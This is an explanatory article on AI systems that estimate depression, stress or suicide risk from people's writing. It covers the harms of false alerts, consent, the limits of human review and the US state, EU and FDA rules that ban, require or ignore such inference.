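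**Writing less openly.** Critics of Samaritans Radar warned that people would censor their tweets, and that Twitter would become a less safe place to look for support. TechRadar's *The Samaritans Radar debacle proved Twitter needs to better understand its users* argued more broadly that people write less, and less interestingly, if anyone may analyze their words without permission. A Samaritans director argued that failing to address distress online also risked driving such discussions "underground".

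None of this measures how people changed their writing. Researchers could find out by comparing what students write in the months before and after a school introduces monitoring, with other schools as a control. If the critics are right, monitoring would also make the estimates less accurate, because distressed people would remove the words that a model relies on, and a model trained on older, more candid writing would fail to flag these people.

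**Being told a false result.** Before a reviewer has looked at the conversation, ChatGPT tells users of Trusted Contact that it may notify someone. A person writing a sad story could therefore learn that the software has flagged them for a possible serious risk of self-harm. Most people would probably shrug this off, but someone already worried about their mental health might take it as confirmation. A trial could test this by giving some volunteers their real estimate from a text model and others no result, then comparing their mood a week later. The comparison would matter most for people the model had wrongly labeled as depressed.

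### Who agrees to be monitored

The backlash against Radar came from people who felt strongly enough to complain, so it doesn't show what most Twitter users thought. NPR cites a Bipartisan Policy Center survey in which 3 in 10 American adults used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health. That doesn't show that people accept being assessed by chatbots, because someone who asks one for advice on sleeping better has not necessarily agreed to an estimate of their suicide risk.

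The objections suggest that people care about what their posts are used for and who is alerted. Radar scanned public tweets, but critics still regarded these as personal expression and objected to their use for an unexpected purpose. They also objected to who would get the alerts. Few people mind when a friend reads their tweet and worries about them, but Radar monitored tweets systematically, on behalf of people the writer might not trust.

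A useful survey would therefore describe specific arrangements instead of asking whether people approve of AI in mental health. It could ask separately about estimates used by a doctor, a school, an employer and an advertiser, and about estimates made from public posts, private messages and conversations with a chatbot. The answers would probably differ a great deal. For example, someone might welcome an alert to their sister but be horrified if the same estimate determined which advertisements they saw.

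### Can human review catch the errors?

Defenders of these systems argue that depression and suicidal thoughts are dangerous when nobody notices them, while many false alarms take only a few minutes of someone's time. In Lawrence, there were about two nonissues for every alert that deserved attention. At that ratio, the alerts are worthwhile on balance if a useful one does more than twice as much good as a false one does harm. This is plausible for an alert that leads to treatment for a suicidal student, but less so if most of the useful alerts concern minor rule-breaking or if a false one can lead to an arrest.

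Human review is supposed to improve this ratio. In *Robust AI for Mental Health Prediction in Social Media*, a post about Chancellor and De Choudhury's review of 75 studies, the researchers warn that acting on wrong predictions without human oversight could lead to "life-altering mistakes", meaning both an overbearing response to someone who is fine and no response to someone who desperately needs help.

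Reviewers see only the conversations that the software has flagged, so they can dismiss false alarms but can't identify people the software missed. To find missed cases, a company would have to let reviewers read a random sample of unflagged conversations as well. This would intrude further on users' privacy, and because crises are rare, reviewers would have to read a great many conversations. At a rate of 0.15% of users, a sample of 10,000 users would contain about 15 people with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

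Little is known about how well review works, even on flagged text. Gaggle's reviewers evidently let through many alerts that schools considered pointless, perhaps because the reviewers knew nothing about the assignment or the student. The students' lawsuit alleges that Gaggle outsources this work to contractors. A teacher can quickly recognize a homework essay, but only after the alert has reached the school.

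OpenAI says that trained people review every notification and that it tries to do this in under an hour. It has not said how often reviewers reject a flag or how often two reviewers disagree. The nearest figure is from a different task, in which mental health clinicians rated whether ChatGPT's replies in difficult conversations were desirable. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing if half of the replies were desirable. Judging from a chat whether a stranger is in danger may be no easier.

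The number of conversations also limits human review. Reviewers spending five minutes on each of 1.35 million people a week would need to number about 2,800, all working full-time. OpenAI's "small team" has far fewer conversations to read, because only linked teenagers and adults with a trusted contact can trigger a notification. If either feature became the default, OpenAI would have to hire many more reviewers, spend less time on each case or raise the cut-off and miss more people.

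Companies could publish some numbers without revealing anyone's conversations: how many flags reached a reviewer, the share that the reviewer rejected, the time until an alert went out, and the share of alerts that the recipient later considered justified. Common Sense Media asked for some of this information in August 2026 in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, including how often the system fails to send an alert when it should. OpenAI can't calculate that failure rate from its alerts alone. It would need to test the system on conversations that clinicians had already judged, including ordinary ones from people who were never in danger.

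## Laws that forbid, require or ignore inference of mental state from text

The United States has no federal statute on AI therapy or mental health chatbots, according to *State Laws on AI Therapy and Mental-Health Chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey by an app maker. The states have written their own rules. Illinois forbids therapists to use AI to detect emotions, while California and New York require some chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. The EU bans software that infers employees' emotions from their faces or voices, but not from the content of their writing.

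### Illinois bans detection by therapists

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, forbids licensed professionals from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states". It also forbids them from letting AI produce treatment plans unless they review and approve the plans, but the ban on detection has no such exception. A therapist who ran a client's emails through a model to estimate a PHQ-9 score would probably break the law, even if she checked the result and the client had agreed.

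The act doesn't define "detect" or "mental states", so exactly what it prohibits is uncertain. It also lets therapists use AI to analyze anonymized data and track clients' progress. Tracking progress is hard to reconcile with the ban if the progress is an improvement in mood.

The clause covers psychologists, social workers, counselors and other licensed therapists. It doesn't cover physicians, so a psychiatrist could use the same model. It also doesn't cover employers, schools or chatbot companies, although they are less able than a therapist to recognize a wrong estimate.

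A separate clause prohibits companies from offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapy includes services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health, so an app that offered to diagnose depression from a diary could violate it. Self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy are exempt. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm.

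Few other states have copied the ban on detection. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont and Nevada alongside Illinois, but these laws vary a lot. According to Moen, Tennessee's law only bars companies from advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional.

An earlier version of a Rhode Island bill included a ban on detecting emotions, according to a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The amended bill, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026), has no such ban and exempts tools that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared. A California bill would have stopped therapists from letting AI detect emotions, according to a State Senate press release. It passed the two chambers by 40 to 0 and 74 to 1, but the governor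 vetoed it on September 30, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

### California and New York require a response to suicidal thoughts

New York requires operators of "AI companions", which simulate a continuing human relationship, to make "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing" suicidal thoughts or self-harm that a user expresses. They must also refer the user to a crisis service (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). The rule took effect in November 2025, and penalties can reach $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

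The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) imposes a similar duty on operators of chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must have a protocol for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Such a protocol needs some way of detecting those thoughts, and *SB 1119* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, describes the 2025 law as requiring protocols to detect them.

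Both laws depend on what a user expresses, so someone who plans suicide but writes only about sleeping badly may never trigger a referral. Neither law requires an operator to look for depression, anxiety or stress.

Neither law sets a minimum sensitivity or a maximum rate of false alarms. California requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but, as the Daily Journal points out, doesn't explain what those are. From July 2027, operators must report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year, but that count won't show what share of users at risk received one. An earlier version of the law, summarized in a California Legislature analysis, would have required regular independent audits, but the final law does not. An auditor could have sent test conversations to the chatbot and counted the failures.

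The California law gives operators a reason to set a low cut-off. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000, while a needless referral costs the company almost nothing. Suppose it values a needless referral at $1 and a missed case at $1,000. By the formula for choosing a cut-off from costs, it should show the crisis line whenever the probability of suicidal thoughts is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. (The real incentive is weaker, because one missed message doesn't necessarily violate a law that requires a protocol.)

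### A stricter law for children

California went further in September 2026 by enacting Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Its main duties begin in July 2027.

The signed law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), gives an operator two options if it determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. This is less strict than Lecher's account, in which operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. An operator that notifies a parent must tell the child, and it must not notify the parent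 if this risks serious harm to the child. Once an operator knows from the conversations that a child has seriously self-harmed, it has to notify a parent if practicable.

The same law requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child's mental health, unless the chatbot is designed for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a medical device. A company may have to judge whether a 15-year-old is about to attempt suicide, but also try to stop its chatbot from telling the same child that they have depression. The law doesn't make clear whether a weekly PHQ-9 estimate that the child never sees, such as Slingshot's model could produce, would count as an attempt to diagnose.

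Adam's Law comes closer than the others to setting a standard of accuracy. Operators must evaluate the risks to children before releasing a chatbot, and outside auditors must describe the tests used to check whether the safeguards work. But the law sets no passing score. The first audits of existing chatbots aren't due until 2029, and companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

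### The EU's ban leaves out written text

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't specify a type of data, but the act defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses biometric data, meaning data from a person's physical or behavioral characteristics, such as their face or voice.

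The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 apply that definition to the ban, so it covers inferring emotions from the way someone types but not from the content of what they write. Under the guidelines, detecting burnout or depression at work doesn't qualify for the medical exception. The ban therefore stops an employer from screening staff for depression by the sound of their voices, but not by the content of their emails. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the ban differently.

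The distinction is hard to justify by accuracy. The objections to emotion recognition in the act's preamble are its limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalizability. Text models have the same weaknesses, as Kelley and colleagues found with tweets and Rai and colleagues with Facebook posts. A better reason for treating text differently is that a broad ban could prohibit harmless tools, such as one that checks whether a customer email sounds rude.

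Text-based tools may still fall under the act's rules for high-risk systems, which include AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behavior. Such systems need an "appropriate level of accuracy", and their instructions must state how accurate the systems are. These rules were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

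### When an estimate becomes health data

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, defines health data as personal data about someone's physical or mental health that reveal their health status. Organizations may not process such data without a specific ground, such as explicit consent. Whether a model's guess "reveals" anything is debatable, but three rulings by the Court of Justice suggest that it does:

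- In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), a Lithuanian case, the court held that publishing the name of an official's partner can indirectly disclose sexual orientation. Information that someone can deduce from other data therefore gets the stronger protection too.
- In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it held that the protection applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it.
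- In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even if they need no prescription and the customer may be buying for somebody else.

None of these cases involved a model that estimates depression from text. But by the same reasoning, a PHQ-9 estimate of 15 for a named person is health data even if the person's true score is 7, because otherwise a company could avoid the rules by using a less accurate model.

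The GDPR also gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. It is less clear how this would work for an estimate. A person could fill in the PHQ-9 to show that the estimate is wrong, but would then have to disclose real health information.

The definition of "consumer health data" in Washington State's My Health My Data Act expressly covers health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. Companies need consent to collect such data beyond what a requested service requires, and consumers can sue. However, the act doesn't protect people acting in an employment context.

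### Medical devices and wellness products

In American law, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease is not a device. The distinction depends heavily on what the maker claims. An app marketed as a way to screen people for major depression would probably need FDA authorization, while an app that runs the same model but is marketed as a way to notice stress could be a wellness product.

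Stress is the easiest of the three states to present as wellness, because it is not a diagnosis. But the DASS Stress scale overlaps so much with generalized anxiety disorder that a company could estimate something close to an anxiety disorder and call it stress.

The FDA has cleared some mental health software, including Rejoyn for depression and DaylightRx for generalized anxiety disorder, both in 2024. Both are prescription treatments that take patients through exercises, and neither diagnoses people from their writing. The agency had authorized no generative AI mental health device by November 2025, when its Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss such devices. The committee, whose advice isn't binding, considered a hypothetical therapy chatbot for adults with depression and how the risks would change if it were available without a prescription.

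Some state restrictions would also depend on FDA decisions. Rhode Island's bill would exempt a tool the FDA has cleared, and Adam's Law would let an FDA-regulated chatbot diagnose children if it also met federal health privacy rules.

### An employer that scores staff messages

Suppose a company with 2,000 employees buys a program that reads their work messages, estimates each person's depression every week and sends managers the names of everyone above a cut-off. The table shows which rules would apply:

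| Rule | Applies? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's ban on detection | No | The employer is not a therapist |
| California's and New York's chatbot laws | No | The program doesn't converse with anyone |
| EU ban on inferring emotions at work | Probably not | The program uses only the content of messages |
| EU rules for high-risk AI | Probably, once they apply | The program monitors workers |
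| GDPR | Yes | The estimates are health data about named people |
| Washington's health data act | No | It excludes people acting in an employment context |
| FDA device rules | Depends | "Depression screening" suggests a device, "team wellbeing" may not |

In Europe, the GDPR would probably make the program unlawful. Consent must be freely given, and employees can't easily refuse an employer who may later decide whether to promote them.

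The most relevant law in the United States is the Americans with Disabilities Act, which is older than any of these AI laws. It allows employers to conduct medical examinations of current employees only if the examinations are job-related and necessary for the business. A weekly depression score could well count as an examination, but employees would have to find out that the program exists and might have to go to court to establish that the Act covers it.

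If the program performed like Slingshot's model and 10% of the staff had a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, it would wrongly flag about 650 people. In Illinois, a therapist could face a penalty for running the same program on one client.

### Bans, duties and accuracy standards

A practical advantage of a ban is that regulators can enforce it without measuring accuracy. State senator Lori Urso, a sponsor of Rhode Island's law, argued in the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Legislation enacted to provide safety guidelines for AI chatbots* (2026) that the way AI systems operate is "often inconsistent with professional standards". But a ban on detection also stops therapists from using models that work. In testimony on the Rhode Island bill, Vieira Baker warned that greater liability would make clinicians reluctant to use even FDA-approved tools, which could reduce access to care.

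That objection is weak in the employer's case. Staff can't easily refuse, and the people who receive the scores have power over them and no training in mental health. A ban is better justified in the workplace than in a therapist's office, where the client can discuss a wrong estimate with someone qualified to correct it.

The argument for a duty to detect is that some people, like Sophie Rottenberg, tell a chatbot what they tell nobody else, and without the duty a company can save money by not looking for signs of danger. But the software has to check everyone's conversations to find the few that show danger, and a company that fears lawsuits over missed cases will tend to flag too many people. The duty is therefore easiest to defend when the response is mild, such as displaying a crisis line.

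An accuracy standard could limit both kinds of error but is hard to write. Where 10% of people are depressed, a program that flagged nobody would satisfy a law that demanded 90% accuracy. Even a minimum sensitivity and specificity would be little protection if the company could choose the test group. A useful standard would require independent tests on the people the system monitors and limit the share of flags that may be wrong. Such tests may be too expensive for a small app that displays a phone number, but it is reasonable to expect a company that sends names to managers to pay for them.
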